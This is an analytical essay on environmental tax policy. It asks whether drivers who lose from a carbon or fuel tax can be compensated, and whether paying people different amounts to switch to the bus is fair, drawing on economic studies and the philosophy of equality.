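A person is inelastic if their switching cost is so high that the tax does not change their choice. E may be inelastic because no bus runs near the factory, or because E enjoys an hour alone in a comfortable car. E pays the same tax in both cases, and the planner sees only that E drives.

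Javaudin and colleagues consider a tax particularly hard on people who live far from work or have no public transport, but their simulation does not show how many people lack a realistic alternative. They removed public transport from the options of about 16,000 commuters (some 7%) who could not use it for their journey, but they left everyone the option of walking. Even a commuter who lives 30 kilometres from work therefore has an alternative in the simulation, though with an enormous switching cost.

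Many people would want to compensate a driver who has no bus but not one who merely dislikes taking the bus. The planner can check whether there is a bus with a map and a timetable, but it can't easily check whether someone has a bad back or is afraid of waiting alone at night. A driver's alternatives can also change over time. In a few years E might change jobs, move house or buy a cleaner car. The tax gives E a reason to make these changes, and good compensation would preserve that reason.

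### Compensation that leaves choices unchanged

A lump sum is a payment that does not depend on what the recipient does. If a commuter receives a lump sum L and pays a tax t for driving, the choice is between

V(car) − t + L and V(bus) + L

L appears on both sides, so it does not affect the choice. It can differ between people, as long as nobody can change their own L by behaving differently. A refund of whatever tax a person has paid fails this condition. It makes driving free again, so A, B and C go back to their cars.

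To compensate everyone exactly, the planner must pay each person a lump sum equal to their loss, which is the smaller of their switching cost and the tax. For A, B and C that means €1, €2 and €3, the same hidden figures that the planner would need for personalised payments. If it asks them, all three will answer "€4". It could give everybody €4 to be sure of covering every loss, but with the original short commutes that would cost €20, and the tax raises only €8.

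Exact compensation isn't always necessary, though. When E drives three times as far, the planner can pay €9.60 to people with long commutes and €1.60 to those with short ones. These payments use up the €16 of revenue. With the cleaner air included, A, B and C again gain €3, €2 and €1, while D and E break even. The planner only has to know how far each person lives from work.

This depends on the commuters themselves benefiting. If the tax instead prevents harm to people along the road, or, in the case of carbon dioxide, to people in other countries and later decades, the five commuters lose €22 and the tax raises only €16. The revenue can't cover their losses, so at least one commuter ends up worse off however the planner divides it.

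Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, considers whether the planner could let people opt out of both the tax and the refund. If the refund is €3.20 for everyone, D and E would opt out, because they pay more than that in tax and would enjoy the cleaner air anyway. Only D and E pay the tax, so there would be no revenue left to refund. A, B and C would then opt out too, and all five would drive.

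### A test for compensation

Sallee treats compensation as a problem of prediction. The planner knows some facts about each household, such as its size, income and address, and bases the refund on them. Let c be a household's loss from the tax and T its refund. The targeting error is the gap between the two, in either direction. Let g be the average benefit per household from the avoided harm, and d the average amount by which losses exceed revenue. Nobody can design refunds from those facts that leave every household better off if

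average error > 2g − d

The proof is short when d is zero, because refunds then add up to the same total as losses. Every euro that one household receives beyond its loss leaves another household a euro short, so shortfalls make up half the total size of the errors. If half the average error is greater than g, the benefits can't cover the shortfalls, even if they all happen to go to the households that are short. When losses exceed revenue, the average shortfall grows by half of d, which gives the general formula.

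An equal refund can pass the test and still leave someone worse off. When everyone is refunded €3.20 and E has a long drive, the average error is €2.64, below the limit of €3.60. D and E are short by €9.60 in total, and the avoided harm is worth €12, enough in principle to cover this shortfall. But E gets only €2.40 of that benefit, which doesn't cover E's part of the shortfall.

### A petrol tax in the United States

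Sallee applied the test to a tax of 10 cents a gallon on motor fuel, using the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which American households report their spending over the past three months. The sample covers 197,668 households from 1996 to 2016. They spent an average of $1,820 a year on fuel, but this varied widely between households, with a standard deviation of $1,716.

He assumed that a 10% rise in the price cuts fuel use by 4% in the long run, and that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $40 of harm. On these assumptions, the tax costs the average household $91 a year, raises $90 and prevents $8.30 of harm. The average error would therefore have to be below about $16 for the tax to have any chance of leaving everyone better off.

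Sallee then predicted each household's loss from its size and composition, marital status, state, income, and whether it was urban. These characteristics explain about 36% of the variation in losses, and the predictions are off by $44 on average. With refunds based on these predictions, 37% of households lose. With an equal refund, a similar share lose, but their average loss is larger.

When Sallee used machine learning to select from 3,352 variables, mostly combinations of the same facts, the error fell by only a dollar. Adding the number of vehicles and spending on home energy lowered the error to about $40, but a refund based on the number of vehicles would also reward people for keeping an extra car.

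Some of the unexplained variation is probably error in the survey, since people don't remember exactly what they spent on petrol. True losses may therefore be more predictable than they appear in Sallee's figures. But the average prediction error would have to fall by nearly two thirds to pass the test, and a planner would have to work with imperfect data too.

The result depends more on how much harm the tax avoids. Sallee also assumed harm of $2 a gallon, instead of about 31 cents, to account for accidents, congestion and local pollution.

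| Fall in fuel use after a 10% price rise | Harm per gallon ($) | Households that lose |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.31 | 37.0% |
| 4% | 2.00 | 15.5% |
| 6% | 2.00 | 9.7% |
| 8% | 2.00 | 6.2% |

Sallee regards the last row as the limit of what is possible, not a realistic estimate. Even in that case, one household in sixteen loses. Compensation is easier when the people who pay also get the benefit. Drivers who pay a congestion toll, for example, get a faster road, and Sallee cites work by Jonathan Hall in which such a toll can leave everyone better off.

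A planner could also predict losses better by using facts more closely tied to fuel use, such as commuting distance. Basing refunds on distance weakens the incentive to live near work, so the tax prevents less harm. By Sallee's formula, using distance helps if the average benefit falls by less than half as much as the average error does. Commuting distance is a good candidate because people seldom change it in response to a small tax.

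A household's past fuel use would best predict its loss from the tax. Governments often give firms free pollution permits based on their past emissions, but a similar scheme for households would need a rule for people who set up home later. It would also need a credible promise never to update the figures, because otherwise people would again gain by using more fuel to raise their future payments.

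Other taxes look even harder to compensate for. Sallee's variables explain 33% of the variation in spending on electricity, but only 13% for alcohol and 5% for tobacco. Tasar finds that if a government replaced a petrol tax with a tax on mileage, the losses would be even harder to predict than those from the petrol tax, because a household's composition and address are poor predictors of its car's fuel economy. The government could not compensate most of the losers, although the change would not be regressive, meaning it would not take a larger share of income from poorer households.

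### Public resistance

Sallee is concerned about a policy's losers for political reasons. A fairly small group with large losses can organise and block a policy that benefits most people. He doesn't think a policy is wrong just because somebody loses. A planner who wants the greatest total welfare has no reason to favour the status quo.

In November 2018, protesters in yellow vests began blocking roads across France, at first over a planned rise in fuel duty, and the government dropped the rise in December. A refund based on income could not have solved the whole problem, because someone who drives 40 kilometres to work may earn the same as someone who takes the metro. *Pigouvian Income Taxation* (Ahlvik, Liski and Mäkimattila, 2024) cites several studies, including one of French households by Thomas Douenne, that found large differences in the burden of energy and carbon taxes among people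 with similar incomes.

Planners can design refunds to reduce opposition even if they can't eliminate losses. If the formula includes a person's state, refunds match losses on average within each state, so no senator represents a state that loses on average. Sallee also tried formulas that put more weight on the largest losses, but they changed the results only slightly because they had so little information to use. A formula that only minimised the number of losers would be absurd, because it would take all the richest person's money and share it out.

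Refunds also use up money that could replace other taxes. If raising a euro through ordinary taxes costs society an extra 30 cents, returning the original €8 to the five commuters reduces the tax's gain by €2.40, from €8.40 to €6. Sallee's calculations include cases where the planner returns only part of the revenue or adds money from elsewhere. The share of losers falls sharply as refunds rise, but whoever supplies the extra money also loses.

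### When a euro is worth more to some people

So far a euro has counted the same whoever loses it. Suppose instead that a euro matters three times as much to C, who is poor, as to D, who is rich. Switching to the bus costs C €3, which is as serious a loss as €9 would be for D. Switching would cost D only €6, so if one of them has to take the bus, D would suffer less. But the €4 tax makes C switch rather than D, because only C's switching cost is below the tax.

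Yet if the planner sent D to the bus in C's place, both would again gain from D paying C €4.50 to swap. Pai and Strack (2022), in *Taxing Externalities Without Hurting the Poor*, study a planner who can't observe how much people value the good, how much the harm bothers them or how much money matters to them. In their model, a tax equal to the harm is the only scheme that leaves no such mutually beneficial change to make, but it is the best scheme only for a planner who gives more weight to the rich.

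A planner without that preference should generally charge a rate that varies with the amount a person consumes, and in some cases should cap consumption or ban it. This prevents some worthwhile trades, which the planner accepts because it can't tell whom to compensate. Pai and Strack apply the model to air travel. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has modelled taxes of roughly this kind. Its six designs (ICCT, 2025) include a levy on frequent flyers and a ticket levy with rebates for a person's first two flights of the year. With full rebates, someone who takes one return trip a year pays no levy, whether rich or poor.

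A simpler response is to lower the tax. Halving it, to €2 for a short commute and €6 for E's long one, reduces E's final loss from €6.40 to €2.40. But C goes back to driving, so the total gain falls from €6 to €5. Whether the lower tax is better depends on how much the planner cares about E.

Ahlvik and colleagues work out how far to go. Each person has a welfare weight, which is the value the planner puts on giving that person another euro. The average weight is 1. The planner can observe incomes but not individual weights, earning ability, switching costs or how much a person suffers from the harm. If the harm tax must be the same at every income, the best rate is

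t = B + (1 − w)/k

Here B is the harm, adjusted for the weights of the people who suffer it, w is the average weight of those who still pollute under the tax, and k is the share of them who would stop if the tax rose by one euro. Raising the tax t by a euro takes a euro from each remaining polluter and spreads it over everyone, which is a gain if w is below 1 and a loss if it is above 1. It also makes some polluters stop, each adding a gain of B − t. The two effects sum to zero at the best tax rate.

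Suppose the harm B is €4, and each extra euro of tax makes 10% of the remaining drivers stop driving. The best tax is €3 if the remaining drivers have an average weight of 1.1, and €5 if their average weight is 0.9. When drivers respond more strongly to the tax, the best tax is closer to the harm.

Under the formula, it matters again whether people cannot switch or prefer not to. Ahlvik and colleagues suggest that a planner might give a high weight to commuters who have no public transport and a low one to people who like to fly on holiday. Other things equal, the tax on commuting should then be below the harm it causes, and the tax on holiday flights should be above the harm they cause. There is also reason to set a lower tax if poorer people find it harder to pollute less, and a higher tax if richer people do.

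Ahlvik and colleagues' main result is that the planner can do better by letting the tax rate depend on income. A rate that rises with income acts as an extra income tax on polluters, so the planner should make the ordinary income tax less progressive to compensate. Whether the rate should rise or fall with income depends on the good. In Finnish data, people with lower incomes were more likely to buy a polluting car, and Ahlvik and colleagues find that a rising rate would improve welfare. For electricity, which richer households use more of, they find that a falling rate would improve welfare.

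Governments already link some environmental policies to income. By 2024, France paid a larger electric-car subsidy to drivers earning less than €14,100 a year, and the United States denied its clean-vehicle tax credit to married couples with incomes above $300,000.

### Should a carbon tax be lower because it is regressive?

Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025), in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, conclude that these concerns hardly change the best carbon tax. In their data on American households, petrol, electricity, gas and heating fuel take up about 11% of spending at the bottom of the income distribution and 5% at the top, so the tax is regressive. At $200 of harm per tonne of carbon dioxide, these goods do about 40 cents of harm per dollar spent. The best single tax is only 0.2 cents lower, or 99.4% of the harm.

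Whether a lower carbon tax has any advantage depends on why poor and rich households spend differently. If a poor household would buy the same things as a rich one with the same income, the planner can offset the carbon tax at each income level by adjusting the income tax. The effects of the two taxes on how much people choose to work then cancel out, so a lower carbon tax has no advantage. A lower carbon tax would have an advantage if people with low earning power needed more fuel than others with the same income, for example because of where they live.

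To separate the two explanations, Craig and colleagues measured how spending on these goods varies with income among 46,918 households, then asked 1,448 people how they would spend a permanent extra $1,000 a year. The answers closely matched the differences between households, so income itself seems to explain most of the pattern. The answers were hypothetical, although the respondents' current spending resembled that of the larger sample. If the tax rate could vary with income, it should be about 1.5 cents below the harm for households with incomes around $100,000 and about 3 cents above it for those near $250,000.

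*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) also gives conditions under which a planner with a well-designed income tax should not distort the prices of goods to redistribute, even though people's tastes differ.

But the calculation by Craig and colleagues leaves out E's loss. They allow carbon use to vary among people with the same income, but assume that the heavy users among them deserve, on average, no more weight than the light users. If D and E earn the same, moving money from E to D therefore does not change welfare. Ahlvik and colleagues, by contrast, let the planner give D and E different weights. The 99.4% figure is therefore good evidence against lowering a carbon tax merely because it is regressive. It is compatible with Sallee's finding that over a third of households lose, and it does not settle what compensation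 a planner owes a driver who has no bus service.

### Who finances the payments

Personalised payments spare E the tax, but someone has to fund them. Suppose the planner covers the cost of a policy by charging each of the five commuters the same amount. The daily results below are in euros, assume E's long drive, and include each commuter's share of the avoided harm.

| Commuter | Tax, equal refund | Tax, refund by distance | Uniform subsidy, equal charge | Personalised payments, equal charge |
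|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.60 | +3.00 | +3.00 | +1.20 |
| B | +3.60 | +2.00 | +2.00 | +1.20 |
| C | +2.60 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.20 |
| D | +1.60 | 0 | 0 | +1.20 |
| E | −6.40 | 0 | 0 | +1.20 |

The total gain is €6 in every column. E does best under personalised payments, because A, B and C receive only their switching costs and the charge is only €1.20 per person. The tax with a refund by distance gives the same result as the uniform subsidy. In both cases, the planner in effect gives people a free allowance for their usual drive and recovers the cost equally from everyone. The planner doesn't need to know switching costs for either policy, but does need to know how much each person would otherwise have driven.

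Governments rarely charge everyone the same amount and mostly rely on taxes on income and spending. If these taxes cost society an extra 30 cents per euro raised, and the five commuters share that cost too, personalised payments leave each of them 84 cents ahead instead of €1.20. Taxpayers who don't benefit from the cleaner air are worse off by their share of the cost. Sallee makes the same point about using outside money to compensate people for a tax. The money comes either from people who would then need compensation themselves, or from the same people through taxes that usually cost them more than they raise.

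Paying people to switch also creates losers, but their losses can be very small. If the Rhône commuters shared the cost equally, each would pay about €1.60 a year for the personalised payments, or about €3.25 for the uniform subsidy. A driver with a 36-kilometre round trip would lose about €170 a year under the tax, even after receiving an equal share of the revenue.

The cost is low partly because the policy cuts emissions by only 3%. Under the straight-line approximation for these commuters, doubling the cut would double both the tonnes avoided and the average cost per tonne. The payments would then cost four times as much, and it would matter more who funded them. A progressive income tax would put most of the cost on high earners, including those who already cycle to work. A sales tax would make households too poor to own a car help pay car owners to take the bus.

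## Is it fair to pay people different amounts for the same outcome?

Under personalised payments, A receives €1 a day for taking the bus and C receives €3, although each spares other people €4 of harm. F, a sixth commuter who has always taken the bus, receives nothing. If the three learn what the others receive, A may well feel cheated and F may well feel foolish.

Javaudin and colleagues call such payments "fully equitable" because each one leaves the recipient's utility unchanged. Araldo and colleagues argue that paying more to people who lose more by switching improves vertical equity, which means treating people differently when their positions differ. They write that the money goes to those who need it most to change their behaviour. In this sense, a rich driver who hates buses needs a large payment, even though they may have no financial need for it.

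### Who keeps the gain

The defence by Javaudin and colleagues shows that no recipient loses, but it also implies that no recipient gains. A's switch produces a net gain of €3 a day, and A gets none of it. A shop that knew the most each customer would pay could charge exactly that and keep the whole benefit of every sale. The planner does the same as a buyer, by paying each person the least they would accept.

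Whether this matters depends on who benefits from the cleaner air. If the six commuters share the €12 of avoided harm and the €6 cost of the payments equally, each ends up €1 ahead, including F. If the benefit goes to people who live along the road, those residents keep the entire gain, even though A and C gave up their cars.

A planner who knows the switching costs could share some of the gain with A, B and C. The planner could do this in at least three ways by spending €9 instead of €6.

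| Rule | Payments to A, B and C (€) | What each keeps after the switching cost (€) | Total cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost only | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Equal pay | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 9 |
| Equal benefit | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 9 |
| Half of each net gain | 2.50, 3, 3.50 | 1.50, 1, 0.50 | 9 |

Equal pay leaves C with no net benefit, while equal benefit pays C twice as much as A. When switching costs differ, no rule can equalise both pay and benefit, so a planner who wants to treat the commuters equally has to decide in which respect. If raising a euro costs society an extra 30 cents, raising the additional €3 costs an extra 90 cents under any of the three rules.

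The defence also depends on its starting point, because utility stays unchanged compared with a world in which everyone may drive without paying for the harm. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem about measuring how well people's lives go. He argued that people can reasonably regret lacking their fair share of resources, but not lacking an unfairly large one, so an account of fair shares has to come first. Similarly, C can complain about losing €3 only if C was entitled to drive for free, an entitlement that Javaudin and colleagues take for granted.

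### Equal pay for equal contribution

A's complaint assumes that people who contribute the same should receive the same, and that A and C contribute the same because each avoids €4 of harm. Most people would accept the first assumption. The second is disputable because it depends on how we measure a contribution, and C gives up three times as much as A to produce the same result.

Researchers who pay volunteers in clinical trials have debated the same question. Persad, Fernandez Lynch and Largent (2019), in *When is it ethical to pay clinical trial participants different amounts?*, divide such payments into reimbursement for expenses such as travel, compensation for time and burden, and incentives, which are whatever else it takes to get people to join. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* draws the same distinction and adds that incentives are based only on the need for participants,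 not on the expenses, time or burden of taking part.

Persad and colleagues think reimbursement and compensation should differ by default when participants' costs or burdens differ, because fairness requires it. They also accept unequal incentives where a study needs them, for example when its second wave of recruits is harder to attract than the first, but they regard incentives as the most controversial of the three kinds of payment. By contrast, the South African Medicines Control Council adopted a proposal that all trials pay the same amount.

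A personalised payment is meant to persuade people to switch, even when it equals their loss, as it does for C, who loses €3 and receives €3. It can therefore leave people who act from conscience uncompensated. Suppose another commuter, H, dislikes the bus as much as C does but takes it anyway out of concern for the neighbours' lungs. H bears a burden of €3 and receives nothing, because H doesn't need to be persuaded. A might be a milder case. A's switching cost of €1 could be a €3 dislike of the bus, less €2 of concern for other people. A would then bear the same burden as C but receive only €1, because A cares more about others.

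So the demand for equal pay is justified if A is merely more willing than C, but not if C's bus ride really is harder than A's. The planner cannot tell which is true because it sees €1 in both cases.

Poverty can also lower the payment a person will accept. Suppose A and C would each lose half an hour a day on the bus. A is short of money and would give up an hour for €2, while C would want €6. The planner therefore pays A €1 a day and C €3 for the same lost time. If its budget is tight, it also turns to A first, since A's switch avoids more harm per euro. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* gives this targeting of poorer people as a reason against repaying trial participants' lost wages. Such repayments leave everyone's income unchanged, much as personalised payments leave everyone's utility unchanged, but they give researchers a reason to recruit the unemployed and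 the low-paid. Accepting €1 leaves A no worse off, but a deal that benefits both sides can still be exploitative if one side uses the other's weak position to keep nearly all of the gain.

The same article suggests a compromise in which equal time, effort, burden and risk should earn an equal reward. Researchers may pay some groups more if the study cannot otherwise recruit them, but may not pay anyone less. For the commuters, a planner could set a minimum payment of €2 for anyone who switches and pay C €3. This would cost €7 a day, €1 more than paying only the switching costs.

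The parallel with clinical trials is limited because a person who declines to join a trial harms nobody, whereas C's refusal leaves other people with €4 of harm a day.

### Reward for reluctance

Another objection is that a payment for doing the right thing should not grow with a person's unwillingness to do it. Personalised payments do. How bad this is depends on the reason for the unwillingness. Two versions of C could both have a switching cost of €3 for different reasons. Stranded C would have to walk 15 minutes to a bus stop, while Keen C has a stop outside the front door but loves driving.

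The question of whether keen C has as strong a claim as stranded C is an example of what philosophers call the problem of expensive tastes. Dworkin's example is Louis, who teaches himself to like plovers' eggs and old claret and then needs more money than other people to be as content as they are. If justice meant making people equally well off, society would have to pay for Louis's dinners. Dworkin concluded that justice should equalise resources instead. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes his view that the distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", meaning that it should reflect what people choose to do with their lives but not the talents or disabilities they happen to have.

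The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed about Louis for a different reason, which was that Louis had chosen to develop the taste. Cohen thought equality required helping someone who loves photography, cannot afford a camera, and cannot help hating cheaper hobbies such as fishing. He also thought people have no claim to compensation for a lack of resources they brought on themselves. According to Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Cohen later softened his view of chosen tastes that rest on a judgement about what is valuable.

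Applied to C, the two views give roughly these answers.

| Why the bus costs C €3 | Claim to compensation, Dworkin | Claim to compensation, Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| No stop nearby, and C could not live elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| C moved away from the stop to have a bigger garden | No | No |
| C loves driving and cannot help it | No, unless C would rather be rid of the craving | Yes |
| C took up driving as a hobby | No | No, or perhaps yes on his later view |

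Both philosophers were concerned with people's overall shares, so a rich C might have no claim in any row. But the table shows that "no bus stop" and "loves driving" are only rough guides to who has a claim, because one person may have chosen to live far from a bus stop and another may be unable to help loving cars.

Cohen also asked whether a person could now overcome a disadvantage, and at what price. Suppose a bicycle would get stranded C to the stop in five minutes and reduce C's switching cost to €1. Over 200 working days, this would save the planner €400 in payments. If the bicycle costs less than that, the planner should offer it. On Cohen's view, stranded C could ask for help with the bicycle but could not insist on the more expensive daily payment.

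### Why no payment satisfies both principles

The economist Marc Fleurbaey turned these intuitions into two principles. The principle of compensation requires that people who differ only in their circumstances end up equally well off. The principle of natural reward requires that people who differ only in things they are responsible for receive the same transfer. The two principles often conflict, though each sounds reasonable.

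The commuters' original switching costs illustrate this. Suppose a road closure forces A, B, C and D to take the bus, and their losses come entirely from the walk to the stop. The length of the walk is a circumstance, but how much a person minds each minute of walking is a taste, and we hold people responsible for their tastes.

| | Minds a minute of walking by 20 cents | Minds a minute of walking by 40 cents |
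|---|---|---|
| Five-minute walk | A loses €1 | B loses €2 |
| Fifteen-minute walk | C loses €3 | D loses €6 |

Under the principle of compensation, C should receive €2 more than A because they have the same taste, and D should receive €4 more than B for the same reason. Under the principle of natural reward, A and B should receive the same sum because their walks are equally long, and so should C and D. The two principles conflict here, because if A and B receive the same sum and so do C and D, the gap between C and A must equal the gap between D and B.

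The two principles conflict because circumstances and tastes multiply each other. If the longer walk cost everyone €2 more, whatever their tastes, the planner could pay C and D €2 more than A and B and satisfy both principles.

Personalised payments follow the principle of compensation by covering each person's full loss, so B receives more than A only because their tastes differ. The planner could instead follow the principle of natural reward by paying everyone 20 cents per minute of walking. A and B would then receive €1 each, and C and D €3 each. The planner would need only a map and one agreed rate, but the payments would fall €1 short of B's loss and €3 short of D's.

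Fewer people also switch under it once the road reopens. If the planner offers these sums to people who are free to drive or take the bus, A and C accept, but B refuses €1 and D refuses €3. The net gain is €4 a day instead of €6, because the planner will not pay for tastes and so loses the €2 net gain from B's switch.

### Why the planner cannot tell the two apart

Stranded C and keen C both refuse €2 and accept €3. They would make the same bid in an auction, since the best bid depends only on the switching cost, and they would pick the same option from a menu if their costs also matched for each extra day. Even months of offers would produce the same records for both. The planner cannot tell from their choices which of them has the bus stop, and so cannot answer the objection about reluctance by estimating switching costs more accurately.

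The planner could use a map to see who has a bus stop nearby, but to apply Cohen's distinction it would have to investigate people's life histories to find out who could have avoided loving cars. Even Dworkin's exception for cravings would require it to ask drivers whether they wish they enjoyed driving less, and C, who is keen on driving, would quickly learn to give whichever answer brought a larger payment.

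In practice, the planner therefore has two coarse options. It can pay only for visible circumstances and lose switches such as B's, or it can pay each person enough to switch and accept that some of the money rewards people for their tastes.

### Paying people to stop doing harm

Some people object to paying drivers at all, because they think whoever causes a harm should bear the cost of dealing with it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a version of this polluter-pays principle in 1972. It requires polluters to bear the cost of the measures that the authorities require to keep the environment in an acceptable state. An order to A, B and C to take the bus would satisfy this version, because they would bear the €6 themselves. A stronger version also makes polluters pay for the harm that remains, as D and E do under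 the tax.

Personalised payments violate both versions of the principle. If the six commuters share the cost equally, F pays €1 a day so that other people will stop polluting the air F breathes. F gains €2 from the cleaner air, so F is better off overall, but someone who believes in the principle will object that F should not have had to pay for it.

Alpízar, Nordén and colleagues (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Targeting an Environmental Rebate*, quote environmental economists who, on a mailing list, made this complaint about payments to landowners. One called a long-term flow of payments "a slap to those who have made these changes on their own initiative", but objected less to one-off payments for permanent changes. By that standard, helping stranded C to buy a bicycle is easier to defend than paying C €3 every day for years.

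A defender of payments can reply that drivers did not make the rules they live by. Stranded C may have taken a job and a house when driving was free and the bus company had no plans to serve the area. This is a good reason to help C through a change, but a weak reason for a permanent payment, and it is no reason to pay someone who starts driving after the planner announces the scheme.

Paying F as well would remove the insult, but it would be expensive. In the Rhône simulation, about 95,000 commuters already travelled without a car before the policy. Giving each of them the average recipient's 52 cents would cost about €49,000 a day, 27 times the cost of the policy's payments, without avoiding any more emissions.

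### Traits that stand in for protected ones

If the planner has to guess switching costs from personal traits, people can receive different offers because of their sex, age or ethnic origin. Suppose a planner finds that women need €3 on average to take a late bus and men need €2, and offers those amounts. A woman who would switch for €2 gets €3, while a man who needs €3 is offered €2 and keeps driving. If the planner could instead pay each person their exact switching cost, women would still receive more on average, but a man and a woman with the same switching cost would receive the same amount.

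Removing sex from the data does not solve the problem if the planner keeps working hours, occupation and neighbourhood, because together these may predict sex quite well. This is called discrimination by proxy, and it can be unintentional, since a program built to predict switching costs will use whatever traits predict them. European Union law treats a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

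Profiles based on behaviour raise the same issue. Araldo and colleagues give the example that older people may mind walking more than younger people do. If so, a profile of travellers who avoid walking will contain many older people, and payments based on that profile will partly depend on age.

Some such differences are fair. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* accepts different payments by age, sex or race if the difference helps the study recruit people it needs and does not reproduce wider injustices. Paying older people more because the walk to the stop is harder for them seems to meet both conditions. Offering less in a poor district because people there will accept less would fail the second condition, even if the planner never looked at anyone's income or ethnic origin.

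A planner could check its offers by randomly offering each person in a sample €1, €2 or €3 and comparing acceptance rates between groups. If two groups accept each sum equally often but the planner usually offers one of them less, their switching costs do not explain the difference in offers. If one group accepts low offers more often, the planner still has to ask whether its members have an easier journey or need the money more.

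For small payments, the simplest remedy is to leave out traits such as age, sex and occupation. In the Rhône model, using them hardly improved on a uniform subsidy, so a planner there would lose almost nothing by ignoring them.

### The tax by the same standards

A uniform tax treats people equally in one sense: every commuter saves €4 by leaving the car at home. Under personalised payments, A gives up €1 by driving, C gives up €3, and D and E give up nothing because nobody has made them an offer, even though each person's driving does the same harm.

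In another sense the tax treats them unequally, because C must sacrifice three times as much as A to avoid the same harm. Anyone who objects to personalised payments because equal contributions deserve equal treatment should object to this too. Personalised payments reduce everyone's sacrifice to zero.

The tax fits the polluter-pays principle well, and F is better off under it than under the payments. F pays nothing, and if the planner refunds the €8 of revenue equally to all six commuters, F receives €1.33 a day.

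The tax does not reward reluctance, but a stranded D and a keen D, both with a switching cost of €6, would still each pay €4. On Dworkin's view, keen D should pay for the harm that an expensive taste does to others, while stranded D has a claim to some help. A planner who fails to distinguish the two versions of C wastes taxpayers' money on keen C under personalised payments, while the same failure under the tax leaves stranded D to pay without help. People who worry more about abandoning someone in need than about indulging someone's hobby will think the tax's mistake is worse, unless the planner uses a map to direct some of the revenue to people without a bus.

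A uniform tax does not depend on personal traits, but it can still burden a protected group more, for example if people with disabilities depend more on cars. The planner can at least justify the rate, because it equals the harm.

### How people react to unequal payment

People's sense of unfairness affects what a policy achieves. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018), in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, ran a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India. They randomly assigned production units to pay coworkers either the same flat daily wage or different wages based on their initial productivity. Where workers could not easily observe each other's productivity, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. It also made coworkers worse at cooperating when cooperation was in their own interest. Where workers could clearly see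 that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no discernible effect.

There is no such difference between A and C, since both avoid one drive. A can see that stranded C has a long walk, but sees keen C receive three times as much for a shorter walk. If commuters react like these workers, payments for visible difficulties will cause less resentment than payments for hidden tastes. Commuters may well react less strongly than the workers, because a few euros for a bus ride matter less than a wage, and commuters don't spend all day beside the people they compare themselves with.

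Attitudes also depend on how the difference comes about. Persad and colleagues recount a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. In one scenario, a photocopying shop pays its only employee $9 an hour. Unemployment rises, the employee leaves, and the owner hires a replacement at the new going rate of $7. Some 73% of people found this acceptable. But 64% found it unacceptable for an employer to hire whichever of four qualified applicants asked for the lowest salary. The first result only weakly supports personalised payments, because the two employees never work side by side and the lower wage follows the market. The hiring case is closer to a planner paying A €1 because A will accept €1.

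The best evidence on people in F's position comes from Alpízar and colleagues, who interviewed 357 landowners in Costa Rica in 2011 and 2012. Halfway through an hour-long survey, each landowner received 5,000 colones (about $10, or half a day's farm wage) and could give some of it to a forest conservation programme. At the end they received another 5,000 colones and could give again. The researchers offered some of them a rebate of half their second gift and randomly assigned the rule that decided who got the offer. They explained the rule to everyone and said there would be no third round, so nobody had a reason to give less in order to qualify for a later rebate.

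One rule offered the rebate only to people who had first given 1,000 colones or less, because they had the most room to increase their gifts. Compared with similar people in a control group, they raised their gifts by 735 colones. But the people it excluded, who had given more than 1,000 colones, reduced their gifts by 456 colones more than similar people in the control group did, or about 11% of what they had first given. The rebate had changed neither their income nor their cost of giving. The estimate for the excluded group is uncertain, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.07.

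The losses outweighed the gains because the rule excluded 71 of the 90 people it applied to. Multiplying each estimate by the number of people in its group gives a fall in total donations of about 200 colones per person.

Two other rules for who gets the rebate help to interpret this result. When the researchers offered it only to landowners in a dry region that needed conservation most, generous people elsewhere reduced their gifts by 226 colones more than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alpízar and colleagues conclude that people resent losing out because of their own good behaviour more than losing out because of where they live. The two estimates differ in that direction, but the p-values imply margins of error larger than the gap between them. Giving the rebate to people who had already given 2,500 colones or more may be fairer, but it did not significantly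 raise their gifts.

In a later laboratory experiment by the same group, *Spillovers from targeting of incentives* (2017), people also gave significantly less after being left out of an incentive because they had given a lot, which makes the Costa Rica result more credible.

The implications for commuters could be serious because there are so many people like F. If just under 4% of the Rhône commuters who already travel without a car took offence and began to drive, and their journeys were as polluting as the ones the planner paid to avoid, they would cancel the whole reduction. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, because cutting a donation leaves the giver with more money, whereas F would have to pay for petrol and parking to protest. People who cycle or take the bus partly from conscience are the most likely to react, and a planner could measure the reaction by testing the payments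 in some towns before others.

### What a published rule, a menu or an auction would change

Araldo and colleagues propose that the planner announce the payment for each profile in advance, so that nobody thinks a black box set the sums arbitrarily. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2015), in an early summary of their experiment, suggest that transparency may explain why workers accept piece rates, which also lead to unequal earnings. But a piece rate is the same for everybody, whereas in the London example regular cyclists would see from the published list that they get nothing for the same trips that earn drivers 91 pence. The generous landowners in Costa Rica knew the rule and the reason for it, and they still gave less. Publishing the payments protects people from arbitrary or hidden treatment and lets outsiders look for proxies, but it also means that F learns exactly why F gets nothing.

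A published rule based on visible circumstances is fairer. If the planner pays 20 cents for each minute's walk to the bus stop, A can see that C receives more because C has a longer walk, and C receives the same as anyone else with that walk, however keen C is.

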